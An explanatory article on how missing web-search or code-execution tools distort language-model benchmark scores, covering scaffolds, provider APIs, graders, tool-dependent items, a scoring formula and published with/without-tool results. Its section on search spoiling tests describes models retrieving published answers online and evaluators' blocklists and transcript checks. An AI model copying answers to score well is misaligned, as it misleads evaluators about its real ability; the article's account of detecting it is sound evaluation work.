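# Evaluating language models on tasks that need web browsing or code execution when the model or the grader lacks those tools

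## Models, tools, APIs and graders

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of prompts and a rule for scoring the answers. Some prompts require more than knowledge and reasoning. A question about yesterday's news requires searching the web, and the sure way to find out what a long program prints is to run it. Whether an AI system can do either depends largely on the software around the model, which the people running the test usually choose. The grader, which is whatever assigns the score, may also need web access or a machine to run code on, and may have neither.

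A tool mismatch occurs when the tools a prompt assumes differ from those the model or the grader has. For example, the question "What did this company's share price close at yesterday?" can create a mismatch if the model or the grader cannot browse the web.

### One tool call, step by step

A language model by itself only produces text. It generates an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, using what it learned in training and its context, the text it receives as input. Facts newer than its training can reach it only through the context. A model can write a correct Python program that adds up a column of figures, but a computer has to run the program to produce the total. The model can also write text that looks like the program's output when no program has run.

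A tool is a facility outside the model that the model can call while answering. The tools that matter most here are web search, a web browser and the code interpreter, an isolated computer in which a model can run code and read the output. The software that connects the model to its tools is the scaffold. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers from the company that makes the Claude models. For the share-price question, one call goes like this:

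1. The scaffold sends the model the question and a list of the available tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, what it does and what inputs it takes.
2. The model writes a short structured request in place of an answer. The request names the search tool and supplies a query, such as the company's name followed by "closing price". The model's output then stops.
3. The scaffold recognises the request and runs the search.
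4. The scaffold adds the search results to the context, after the question and the model's request, and sends the whole text back to the model.
5. The model continues from there, either with an answer or with a further request, in which case the cycle repeats.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle using a question about the weather in Paris. It adds that OpenAI inserts the tool descriptions from step 1 into the instructions at the top of the context, where they take up space like any other text. The model never receives the code behind a tool. For a search engine, it receives only a few lines of description and the search results, so it can't use the search engine if the scaffold leaves out the description.

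A model may need to call several different tools to answer one question. Google's *Using Tools with Gemini API* gives the example of finding the square root of Google's latest stock price, where the model first searches for the price and then runs Python code to compute the root.

Either the developer or the model's provider can run the scaffold. For some tools, the developer's own program runs each request and returns the result. For others, including web search and code execution, the provider can run the whole cycle on its own servers and send the developer a finished answer. This is convenient for evaluators, but it can hide failures. The provider limits the number of rounds in a cycle, and when Claude reaches the limit, Anthropic returns an unfinished answer marked as paused. A test script that ignores the mark will score the unfinished answer. A failed search is even easier to miss.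 Anthropic's *Web search tool* explains that the API reports success for the whole request even when the search inside it ran into an error, which appears only in the body of the response. A script that checks only the overall status will wrongly record that the model had working search.

A model that has a tool may also not call it, because by default the model's output determines whether a call takes place. According to Anthropic, Claude searches for information such as current prices but answers questions about things such as established facts directly. OpenAI says only that its models will "typically" search when a prompt asks for information more recent than their training data. Developers can override the default. For example, OpenAI has a setting that requires at least one call and another that forbids calls, which imitates a model without tools.

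### Model, API and consumer product

A model, its API and the consumer product built on it are different things, though people use "GPT" and "ChatGPT" interchangeably. The model is the trained network, a large file of numbers. The API is the programming interface through which developers, and nearly all evaluators, send it prompts. The consumer product, such as the ChatGPT website, is an application in which the company has put a scaffold around the model, with tools and standing instructions of its own choosing. Someone who types the share-price question into the product may get yesterday's closing price with a link, while an evaluator who sends the same words to the same model through the API gets an outdated figure or an apology for not being able to provide the price.

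In ChatGPT, for example, the code interpreter works behind the file-upload and data-analysis features, as Real Python's *OpenAI Code Interpreter* notes, whereas a developer using the API has to add it to the request. This gap was harder to close for part of 2023, when ChatGPT had tools that OpenAI's API lacked. Anthropic later added a search tool to its API, and Mousicos (2025) reported the launch in May of that year in *Anthropic Announces New API Web Search Tool for Claude AI*.

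### What the APIs offer in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now all offer web search and code execution through their APIs. Both tools are off by default, and developers turn one on by naming it in the request. OpenAI's *Web search* and *Code Interpreter*, Anthropic's *Code execution tool* for Claude, and Google's *Code execution* for running Python all describe this arrangement. Google's search tool for its Gemini models works the same way.

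The exceptions are the ready-made agents that two of the companies sell through their APIs, which include both the model and the scaffold. Anthropic's *Tools* describes the toolset for its Managed Agents, and Google's *Antigravity agent* describes an agent that can browse the web and run code in a sandbox (an isolated computer) that Google hosts.

| Interface | Web search | Code execution |
|---|---|---|
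| OpenAI, Responses API | Off unless requested | Off unless requested |
| Anthropic, Messages API | Off unless requested | Off unless requested, but recent versions of web search bring it along |
| Google, Gemini API | Off unless requested | Off unless requested |
| Anthropic, Managed Agents | On once the developer includes the toolset | On once the developer includes the toolset |
| Google, Antigravity agent | On | On |

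Even within one company, a model's access to tools can depend on the API. OpenAI's older Chat Completions API, which many existing test scripts may still use, offers web search only through a special model, gpt-5-search-api. That model searches before every answer, even when the question doesn't call for it. An evaluator who wants to test the newer gpt-6.2-astra with OpenAI's search has to use the Responses API.

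Web search tools also differ in what they can retrieve and whether they run code. OpenAI's tool can draw on live third-party feeds, including one for finance, which the share-price question needs. It also has an offline mode that returns only stored or indexed results, so a model in that mode may not find yesterday's closing price. Newer versions of Claude's search tool let the model write and run code that filters results before they enter the context, and Anthropic provides the code execution automatically. An evaluator comparing "search only" with "search and code" would therefore have to turn the filtering off. The available versions also depend on the platform. Anthropic's *Web search tool* page lists only the basic version for the same Claude models on Google Cloud, where Google manages the service.

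Code execution tools vary at least as much, so "with code execution" in a results table could mean any of the following setups. Google's standard tool runs only Python, for up to 30 seconds, and developers cannot install more libraries. Google's Antigravity agent can install packages and run other languages. OpenAI's Python sandbox has one gigabyte of memory by default, and developers can request up to 64. Claude's sandbox runs shell commands as well as Python, on one processor with about five gigabytes of memory, but it has no internet access. A Claude model with code execution but no search could calculate a year's return from a list of share prices, but it could not look up yesterday's prices.

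Search fees are modest. Anthropic charges $10 per thousand searches and estimates that a question about a single fact takes one to three searches, so a benchmark of 10,000 such questions would cost at most about $300 in search fees. The text of the results costs extra because it counts as input to the model. Cost alone is a weak reason to test a current model without search, at least on short factual questions.

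Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network for anyone to download, come without a search engine or a computer to run code on. Developers may have trained the model to write tool requests in a particular format, but someone has to supply the scaffold that carries them out. On the model-serving platform described in Modular's *Function calling*, the model returns the request and the customer's own code runs it. Some hosts supply tools themselves. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, offers a search tool, which it documents in *Web Search*. The same open-weight model can therefore have web access at one host and none at another, and readers can't tell from its name on a leaderboard which setup the evaluators tested.

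Even a complete scaffold that gives every model the same tools may suit one model better than another. Anthropic trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that used Anthropic's own formats for tools such as the command line and the file editor, and says that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom equivalents.

### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader is a string match, a few lines of code that compare the model's answer with a reference answer (a correct answer stored with the prompt). It costs little to run, always gives the same answer the same grade, and needs no web access. But it can reject acceptable answers. If the stored closing price is "187.20", a strict match rejects "about $187" and perhaps "187.2", unless its author has allowed for such variants.

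The usual grader for programming tasks is a test suite, often of unit tests, which are small programs that run the model's code on chosen inputs and check the results. This grader must be able to execute code. Its verdicts are only as reliable as the tests, since a program can pass them all and still fail on an input they don't cover.

People can grade almost anything, including long answers that string matching cannot handle. A person grading the share-price answer can check it on a financial website if the instructions and the time per item allow it. Otherwise, the person can only judge whether the figure seems plausible.

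A judge model is a language model that grades answers. The evaluator sends it the question, the answer and some instructions, and it returns a verdict or a score. Judges are much faster than people and more flexible than string matches, which makes them attractive for open-ended answers. Their ability to check an answer depends heavily on whether the evaluator also supplies a reference answer. If the question asks for a closing price, for example, a judge that has the correct figure only needs to compare two numbers, but otherwise it has to determine the price itself, which is the same problem the model under test faced. The evaluator also reaches the judge through the same kind of API. If the request names no tools, the judge has neither search nor a code interpreter, even if the model under test had both.

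Evaluators commonly check a model judge by measuring how often it gives the same verdict as human graders. Agreement is useful evidence, but if neither grader has access to a stock's closing price, both can accept the same wrong figure.

### Validity and the four combinations

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it, so the same score can be valid for one purpose and misleading for another. Suppose a model without web access fails every question about recent share prices. This result is sound evidence of how the model performs from memory, and if the evaluators wanted to measure that, they were right to leave search off. It is poor evidence of what the model could do with a search engine, and even poorer evidence about a consumer product that includes one.

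Giving some models a tool that others lack can reverse their ranking. Suppose a benchmark has 100 prompts, 30 of which require a web search. Model A, which has no search, answers 56 of the other 70 correctly and none of the 30, for a score of 56. Model B, which has search, answers 42 of the 70 and 24 of the 30, for a score of 66. B scores ten points higher, although A answered 14 more prompts correctly on the part of the test where search made no difference. The totals are correct for the two systems as tested, but they don't show which would score higher if both could search.

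That example covers only the model's tools, but the grader can also have or lack tools, which gives four combinations. The table shows them for the share-price question, assuming nobody has stored a reference answer.

| | Grader can search | Grader cannot search |
|---|---|---|
| **Model can search** | The model finds the closing price and the grader confirms it. The score reflects how well the model searches and reports. | The model may give the right price, but the grader has no means of confirming it and may mark it wrong. |
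| **Model cannot search** | The model declines or guesses, and the grader can catch a wrong price. The verdict is sound, but the low score reflects missing equipment. | The model declines or guesses, and the grader cannot tell a lucky guess from a wrong one. A confident invention may pass. |

A reliable stored price changes the right-hand column because the grader can then check the figure without going online. It can also tell a lucky guess from a wrong one. The model without search still can't look up the price, so its low score still reflects the missing tool.

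The word "yesterday" adds another complication because a model has no clock. In an example from Microsoft's *Use the functions tool*, the model responds to "Hello" directly but has to call a tool to answer "What time is it?" Unless the scaffold supplies the date, a model with a working search engine can return the right company's price for the wrong day. The grader can make the same mistake. If it looks up "yesterday" on Thursday to mark an answer written on Tuesday, it will compare Monday's price with Wednesday's.

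## How a benchmark prompt comes to depend on the web or on running code

A tool-dependent item is a benchmark prompt that a model cannot answer reliably without a particular tool. The share-price question is an obvious example. The dependence is harder to spot in other prompts, and some need a tool only for certain models. Benchmark developers therefore need a way to recognise such prompts and a policy on whether to keep them.

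### Four ways to presuppose a tool

Some prompts refer to material they don't include. "Summarise the article at this address" requires a browser, and "find the error in the attached spreadsheet" requires the file and a way to open it. Pasting the article into the prompt removes the need for a browser. If the address leads to a page behind a login, or only the original user ever had the file, no model can complete the task, even with a browser.

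Other prompts ask for facts that the model never learned, usually because they are newer than its training data or keep changing. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces standing instructions that tell a conversational agent when to search. They list news, weather, prices, sports, policies and releases, along with requests that need current knowledge only as an intermediate step. Their example is a request for a picture of the current president, which requires a search to find out who the president is. An old fact can also require a search if too few pages mention it for the model to have retained it.

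Third, a prompt can depend on running code because it requires a computation too long to carry out reliably in text. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the school method takes 400 single-digit products, plus the carrying. Suppose a model gets each product right 99.9% of the time, its errors are independent, and it never catches them. It will then get all 400 products right about 67% of the time (0.999 to the power of 400). For two 50-digit numbers, which take 2,500 products, the probability is about 8%. A code interpreter returns the exact answer in both cases.

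Finally, a prompt can ask for a product that someone has to run or download. *Cookie-Bench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,000 requests for web pages and browser applications, and its running example is a Super Mario game. A model can write the game's code without any tool, but someone has to play the game to find out whether it works. In the example, all the mechanics were in place, and only playing the game revealed that the character's jump was too short for the gap. A model that can only write text cannot meet a request for a finished PDF, because it cannot deliver a file.

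One prompt can combine several of these. "Chart this year's unemployment figures and send me the image" needs recent data and a file.

### Dependence varies with the model and the date

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested recent models without any tools on four benchmarks designed for tool-using systems. A question counted as solved if at least one of four attempts was right, which gives lucky guesses more chances to count. Across 24 model-benchmark pairs, the share of questions solved ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%. On BrowseComp, which was built to test web browsing, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions from memory and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4%. MiniMax therefore solved at least 24% of the questions that make up the benchmark without search when DeepSeek did not, so labeling those questions "needs search" or "doesn't need search" would be wrong for one of the two models.

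The date matters because each new generation of models trains on later text and absorbs more of the answers to an old benchmark's questions. To limit this, LiveBrowseComp uses 335 questions that each depend on a fact published in the previous 90 days. It excludes widely reported events, which models can pick up within days through updates after the main training. No tested model reached 2% without tools, though that figure will become outdated as the questions age. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) describes 800 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, and an automated process that replaces over-exposed questions with new ones based on fresh facts. Models scored under 11% without web tools and under 50% with them.

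A question about recent news does not always require web search. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared chatbots with search on and off, using 14 days of questions about news from the United States and Canada. With search off, the chatbots still answered 51% to 61% of the questions correctly. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, but a benchmark builder who labelled every question as search-dependent would have mislabelled many of them.

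The need to run code shifts in the same way. If a newer model gets each single-digit product right 99.99% of the time instead of 99.9%, its success rate on the 20-digit multiplication rises from 67% to 96%, so there is much less reason to give it a code interpreter for the same prompt.

### How builders detect dependence

One method is to record what people used to answer each question. Annotators for GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants, listed the tools they used. For *LiveBrowseComp*, annotators documented every page they visited, and a separate team discarded the question if they found older substitutes for all the recent pages. Such records are concrete and easy to audit, but they describe a person's needs. A person may look up a date that every current model has memorised, or use a calculator when a model wouldn't need one.

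Benchmark builders with too many prompts to review by hand can have a model screen them. *VoxMind* (2026), which presents a spoken dialogue system, used a model to score each query from 0 to 4 for its dependence on tools. Queries that called for general knowledge, creative writing or logic scored low, while those that called for real-time information, private data, precise calculation or contact with outside systems scored high. The paper used the scores to clean training data, but the same screen would work on a benchmark. But the score depends on the query's wording and not on which model will be tested, so it can't separate a question that MiniMax, for example, has memorised from one that it hasn't.

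*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained a simple statistical classifier to detect whether a prompt needs a tool, using the internal numbers a model computes from the prompt before it starts to write. Across six models, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random prompt that needs a tool above a random prompt that doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5. The method requires access to the model's internals, so people who can reach the model only through an API can't use it.

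The most direct way to test whether a prompt needs a tool is to run the model without it. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) ran each model ten times per question without tools and called the tool necessary if the model failed even once. Which questions needed a tool differed substantially between models, for arithmetic as well as for factual questions. The rule is strict, since a model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time still has about a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten runs.

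*RECON* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long case files, uses a looser test. Three models attempted each of 1,604 questions without the files, and *RECON* flagged a question if at least two of them got it right. Refusals and wrong answers both counted as failures. The evaluation set has 1,414 questions, and *RECON* notes that the three models' scores on it without the files are too low because the filter removed questions they could answer. Any benchmark that filters this way and then reports a low score without tools for the same models has the same problem. LiveBrowseComp's result of under 2% is better evidence, since it selected questions by the date of the facts and the obscurity of the events.

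Running the model both with and without the tool gives more information, but the difference between the two scores is only a minimum for the number of questions that need the tool. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) made this comparison on tasks that included multiplying large numbers, and found that using a tool can lower a model's performance on tasks where the model doesn't need it. Suppose a model answers 57 of 100 questions correctly without search and 93 with it. The difference of 36 is the number of questions it got right only with search minus the number it got right only without search. If it got four right only without search, it got 40 right only with search. The study of news chatbots also treats its difference as a minimum, reporting that at least 31% to 46% of its questions required search.

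A poor tool can make the comparison much more misleading. In one *LiveBrowseComp* experiment, search still worked, but the collection it searched no longer held any document supporting the right answer. MiniMax M2.5 then solved only 8.0% of the questions, against 44.5% without search. A builder comparing those figures might conclude that search was useless for these questions, when the problem was that the collection lacked the supporting documents.

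### What recent filters remove

Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *XDomainBench*, built 8,598 multi-turn conversations that test scientific reasoning across disciplines. They rejected any turn that relied on "external hyperlinks, hidden files, or unstated private context". Six doctoral students checked half of the dataset by hand, with "no hidden dependencies" on their checklist, and found problems of any kind in 0.4% of the samples. Other rules excluded factual questions with underspecified answers and coding tasks whose results nobody could verify. None of these rules covers long calculations, so a self-contained prompt that needs a code interpreter could pass.

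For Cookie-Bench, a judge model screened each request against seven criteria, two of which concern outside resources. The first requires that a self-contained page can fulfil the request in an ordinary browser, without proprietary services, live external APIs or private datasets. The second flags requests that need specific third-party addresses, paywalled material or a user's own login. Requests that fail the first are rejected automatically, while those flagged only under the second go to expert reviewers. Yang and colleagues had no reason to filter out products that need to be run, because the whole benchmark consists of such products and their evaluation system includes a browser.

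Some builders filter in the opposite direction and keep only the prompts that need a tool. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection selected tasks to train its Beam model to search the web. These are training tasks, but a search benchmark could use the same rules. Reflection dropped questions that a model could answer without search, because it had probably memorised them. It also dropped questions whose solution required pages its search tool couldn't reach, either because the search provider's index lacked them or because they were behind a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors. The remaining questions are fair to a model that uses Reflection's search provider. Another provider has a different index, so some of the remaining questions may be impossible with it and some of the dropped ones may be easy.

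A benchmark of recent facts may still exclude facts that keep changing. LiveBrowseComp leaves out answers that could change within its 90-day window, such as running box-office totals and league standings, because each question needs one stable reference answer. That rule would allow a question about a share price on a named date but not one about "yesterday's price".

### Prompts from real users, and what filtering costs

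Two well-known benchmarks draw their prompts from real conversations, and neither has a stated rule about tools. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard-Auto from 200,000 prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models' answers. They removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English text. GPT-4-Turbo then checked each prompt for seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. The team kept prompts that showed at least six and sampled 500 of them. A prompt about that week's software release could pass this filter, even though answering it may require the web.

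For *WildBench* (2024), Lin, Deng and colleagues chose 1,024 tasks from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between real users and chatbots. They filtered by length, number of turns, language, toxicity and similarity, dropped tasks that three models all rated as easy, and had people remove nonsensical ones. They kept the mix of task types close to that of the original conversations. One task asks for an essay on the global impact of the G20 summit with plenty of factual and empirical data. A model can write this essay from memory but can't include the latest figures without a search, so the task depends only partly on the web. A yes-or-no filter can't record that partial dependence.

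Developers can also filter the responses instead of the prompts. Reflection used WildChat prompts to start conversations for training Beam. It checked the responses to time-sensitive prompts and to tasks that needed live data or missing tools, and removed the responses in which the model guessed instead of admitting what it didn't know or couldn't do. A prompt that needed a missing tool could therefore stay in the training data if the response was honest.

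Builders who filter prompts can lose a large share of what real users need. For *AssistantBench* (2024), a benchmark for models that browse the web, 20 people contributed 128 tasks, and the builders dropped 56 (44%). Some of the discarded tasks were time-dependent, such as finding the cheapest ticket for that night's performance of The Lion King in New York. Others had many correct answers, such as free places in Barcelona with Gaudí statues. Time-dependence therefore removed at most 44% of the tasks. In Cookie-Bench, automatic rejections of real users' requests were mainly due to external dependencies and vague intent, while requests that hired writers composed for the benchmark were rejected mainly for other reasons. People who want a web page evidently often want it connected to a particular site or service.

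The Cookie-Bench filter also conflicts with the benchmark's own list of task types. The list includes tools that fetch live data through an external API, such as a real-time exchange-rate page, but the filter rejects requests that require live external APIs. Requests of this type can presumably stay only if made-up data is acceptable, even though the user wanted live data.

Filtering out prompts that require search can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example of models A and B, 30 of 100 prompts required search, and B, which could search, won 66 to 56. If the builder deletes those 30 prompts, A wins 80% to 60%. The new result compares the models fairly on questions that need no search, but it is a bad guide for someone choosing between the two systems as they stand whose own questions resemble the original 100.

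Real benchmarks offer some evidence that the choice of tasks matters this much. On AlpacaEval, an older benchmark of mostly simple requests for information, a tuned 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 beat the standard 70-billion-parameter version 44.7 to 34.4. On WildBench, the larger model won 60.4 to 53.9. Lin and colleagues attribute AlpacaEval's result partly to its selection of tasks and partly to its grading method.

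However, a benchmark can discard most of what users type and still predict which models they prefer better than a random sample of their prompts does. Li and colleagues ranked models on 250 random WildChat prompts and on 250 that had passed their quality filter, then compared each ranking with one from human votes. The correlation was 0.455 for the random prompts and 0.915 for the filtered ones, where 1 would mean the same order. Their filter selected for quality and difficulty, so the result doesn't show that removing tool-dependent prompts would help.

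Builders can also repair a prompt instead of deleting it. Cookie-Bench's reviewers replaced the names of proprietary products with generic descriptions and merged some multi-turn conversations into single self-contained requests, without changing the functional requirements. Repair works less well when the task is meant to test search. If the builder pastes the needed article into the prompt, a model without web access can answer it, but the prompt then tests reading instead.

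## Scores of models tested without the tools a task assumes

When evaluators test a model that lacks tools on a benchmark with tool-dependent prompts, the total score combines the model's accuracy on prompts that need no tool with its accuracy on those that do, where it can only use its memory or guess. A short formula shows how much each accuracy contributes to the total and when the total ranks two models in the wrong order.

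### A formula for the mixed score

Let f be the share of items that depend on a tool, a the model's accuracy on the remaining items, and g its accuracy on the tool-dependent items without the tool. In a benchmark of N items, the model answers a(1 − f)N of the ordinary items correctly and gfN of the tool-dependent ones. Dividing the sum by N gives the score:

S = (1 − f)·a + f·g

If a model without the tool has zero accuracy (g) on the fraction f of items that require it, its score cannot exceed 1 − f. For example, when a quarter of the items require search, a model that answers none of them correctly but gets all the other items right scores 75%. Usually g is above zero, because models remember some of the facts and guess others. Giving the model the tool changes its accuracy on these items from g to t. The missing tool therefore lowers the score by f·(t − g), provided that accuracy on the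 ordinary items stays the same. That accuracy may fall, since a tool can make a model worse at questions it could have answered alone.

The table shows the formula applied to two invented models with f = 0.25. Model B has memorised many more of the facts tested in the tool-dependent items.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary items (a) | 80% | 76% |
| Accuracy on tool-dependent items, without the tool (g) | 5% | 30% |
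| Accuracy on tool-dependent items, with the tool (t) | 70% | 60% |
| **Total without the tool** | 61.25% | 64.5% |
| **Total with the tool** | 77.5% | 72% |

Model A's total without the tool, for example, is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.6125. A is better than B on ordinary items and makes better use of the tool, but it scores lower than B when neither model has the tool. A gains 3 points over B on ordinary items (0.75 × 4), while B's memorised facts gain it 6.25 points over A on tool-dependent items (0.25 × 25). With these accuracies, B scores higher without tools whenever tool-dependent items make up more than about 14% of the benchmark.

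In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, only one model could search. Here both models have the same access to tools, so treating models equally does not prevent a reversed ranking. The difference in memory is also realistic, because MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored about 24 points apart on BrowseComp without tools.

B's advantage also depends on the age of the questions. If the benchmark's builders replaced the tool-dependent items with questions about last week's events, g would fall to nearly zero for both models. A would then lead B about 60% to 57%, even without the tool.

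A reader cannot tell from the total score alone how a model did on each group of items. A's score of 61.25% could equally come from a model with 65% accuracy on ordinary items and 50% on tool-dependent ones. Telling the two models apart requires the accuracy on each group, so someone has to label the items first by whether they need tools.

### GAIA in 2023

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 466 questions for general-purpose assistants, published when evaluators could hardly give a leading model the right tools. The questions are simple for people but often tedious. One asks for the number of participants in a clinical trial, as listed on the website of the US National Institutes of Health. An annotator with a web browser found the answer, 90, in eight minutes. Other questions come with a spreadsheet, an image or a sound recording.

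Every question has one short correct answer, so a string match that allows for formatting differences can grade the responses. The questions fall into three levels. Level 1 questions generally need at most one tool and five steps. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools. Level 3 questions can take any number of steps and tools.

OpenAI offered no API for GPT-4 with plugins, the add-ons that gave the model tools inside ChatGPT, so the GAIA team typed the questions into ChatGPT by hand. For each question, the team guessed which abilities mattered most, then chose either a mode that could read files and run code or up to three third-party plugins, often a link reader, a web browser and a computation tool. Plugins kept changing or disappearing from the store, and OpenAI withdrew its own search tool for a while because the tool could get around paywalls.

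Mialon and colleagues call the score with plugins an "oracle" estimate of what GPT-4 might do with stable tools that it selected itself. Picking the tools by hand removed one way for the model to fail. But the estimate is not an upper limit, because GPT-4 could use either code execution or plugins, and some questions may have needed both.

| | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) |
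|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no plugins | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no plugins | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% |
| AutoGPT, running GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4, plugins chosen by hand | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| First page of search results | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |

Weighted by the number of questions at each level, GPT-4 scored about 4% without plugins and 15% with them, while people scored 92%. The people had browsers and could open the attached files, so it is fairer to compare their score with GPT-4's 15%, which is still 77 points lower. Unreliable plugins may explain part of that gap, but GPT-4 also failed on puzzles that needed no tools, including one about a dismantled Rubik's Cube.

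Two transcripts show GPT-4 answering the same question with and without browsing. The question asks in what city some specimens from Vietnam ended up. Without browsing, GPT-4 replied that it could not look this up and answered "Unable to provide", which counted as wrong. With browsing, it ran one search, found a catalogue whose title named St Petersburg, and answered correctly.

Even so, GPT-4 without plugins solved some questions for which annotators had used the web. The team attributes this mainly to the model combining memorised facts into an answer. The annotators had to choose questions whose final answers did not appear online in plain text, but they could not prevent a model from having memorised the intermediate facts. This memorisation raises g above zero in the formula.

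AutoGPT, an open-source scaffold that lets GPT-4 select its own tools, solved one of GAIA's 245 Level 2 questions, while GPT-4 without tools solved about six. The GAIA team suspected that the way AutoGPT called GPT-4's API was the cause. A score obtained with tools can therefore also underrate a model if the scaffold is poor. All these scores are for systems from 2023 and don't show how current models would do on GAIA.

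### The same model with and without tools

The clearest way to measure the effect of a missing tool is to test the same model with and without it. Developers now publish such pairs of scores, often in system cards, the reports on tests and risks that accompany new models. One pair for o3, a reasoning model from 2025, is split across two documents. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives o3's accuracy without web access on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand factual questions with short answers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the model's accuracy with browsing.

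Two pages of an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, give further pairs of scores. *Humanity's Last Exam* covers the benchmark of that name, which has 2,500 questions at the frontier of human knowledge, and *Section 6* covers BrowseComp. For code execution, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports results on GDP.pdf, a set of 100 real-world tasks involving PDF documents.

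| Benchmark | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | o3 | 54% | 95.4% (browsing) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% (search and code execution) |
| BrowseComp | Claude Mythos Preview | 24.0% (extended reasoning also off) | 86.9% |
| GDP.pdf | Claude Fable 5 | 29.8% | 87.6% (Python) |

Browsing cut o3's wrong answers on SimpleQA from 46% to under 5%. The two figures come from different documents, and the version of o3 may have differed slightly between them, but a small update is unlikely to explain so large a drop. Without web access, SimpleQA mostly measures how many facts a model has stored, and small models store fewer. OpenAI measured accuracy of 55% for gpt-5-thinking, 22% for its mini version and 11% for the smaller nano version. The 22% is a poor guide to how well the mini version would do with a search engine.

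Flaws in a benchmark start to matter when models have web access. ChatGPT agent, which can browse and run code, scored 91.4% on SimpleQA, four points below o3. OpenAI reviewed the results by hand and found cases where the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible grading flaws, such as answers based on Wikipedia pages that may be inaccurate. When scores are this high, a lower score may mean that the system checked its facts more carefully than the benchmark's builders did.

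The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is much smaller, at 7.9 points. Many of its questions test expert reasoning, which a search engine cannot supply. Like any such difference, the gain gives only a minimum for the share of questions that needed tools.

The difference between the two BrowseComp scores overstates the effect of the tools, because the run without tools also had extended reasoning switched off. The 24.0% from that run is still useful as a real value of g on a benchmark meant to require browsing. According to the summary, this score suggests that some of the answers were in the model's training data.

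Without tools, Fable 5 scored 29.8% on GDP.pdf and GPT-5.5 scored 24.9%. Fable 5's score rose to 72.7% with an internal Anthropic scaffold, and nearly tripled, a gain of 58 points, with Python tools. The five-point gap between the two models is much smaller than the gain from Python, so it is weak evidence of which model would do better on the same documents with a code interpreter.

Readers are most likely to make a misleading comparison when they take scores from different rows of different tables. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5*, a software vendor's review, cites Anthropic's figure of 59.0% for Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools, so Fable 5, the newer model, was about two points ahead. Comparing Fable 5's score with the 64.7% that Mythos Preview reached with tools would wrongly suggest that Fable 5 was almost six points behind.

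However, a missing tool does not always change which model does better. OpenAI also had gpt-5-thinking and o3 write long factual answers, such as biographies, and counted the false claims. Gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, both with browsing and without it.

### When search spoils the test

Adding a tool can also make a score less valid. Without web access, SimpleQA tests how well a model recalls facts and how often it states falsehoods when it can't recall them. With a search engine, it tests whether the model can find a page and copy a fact from it, so o3's score of 95.4% with search is not evidence of good recall.

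The problem is worse for tests of reasoning, because a model that finds a published solution online can score well without solving anything. OpenAI calls this contamination, a word that more often refers to test answers in the training data. It says ChatGPT agent's constant web access makes its abilities harder to measure, so for some tests OpenAI reported scores only for models without browsing.

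Contamination of this kind changed one comparison with human experts. ProtocolQA, part of a collection of biology questions called LAB-Bench, describes laboratory procedures that contain a serious error and asks how to fix them. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the multiple-choice questions as free-text questions and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs, whose median score was 42%. A version of o3 trained not to refuse requests had earlier scored 43% with browsing, but its score fell below the scientists' median after further work to remove contamination.

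GAIA's annotators listed the tools they used, but in describing the ProtocolQA baseline, OpenAI does not mention whether the scientists could search the web. A model with browsing had an advantage over them if they worked from memory, while a model without browsing was at a disadvantage if they could look things up.

Evaluators can try to let a model search the web while keeping it from finding the answers. For Mythos Preview's run on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Anthropic blocked web pages known to discuss the benchmark. *Section 8*, from the same online summary, explains that the filter looks for certain strings in a page's address, so it will miss an answer copied to a site whose address contains none of them. Claude Opus 4.6 also read every transcript for signs that Mythos Preview had retrieved an answer, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases as incorrect.

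Marking copied answers as incorrect can make the score too low. Suppose a model can solve half of a benchmark's questions itself and finds published answers to a random 10% of the questions. Its score rises from 50% to 55%. If the evaluators catch every copied answer and mark it wrong, the score drops to 45%, because the model could have solved half of those questions without copying. Blocking the pages that contain the answers avoids this error by making the model attempt the questions, but it only works for pages on the blocklist.

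### A fair measure or a lower bound

A score without tools is a fair measure of a model that will run without them, which is common. OpenAI says that many queries through its API do not use browsing, and that it trained GPT-5 to work with and without it. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on computers with no internet connection would also want to know how often the model answers correctly from memory.

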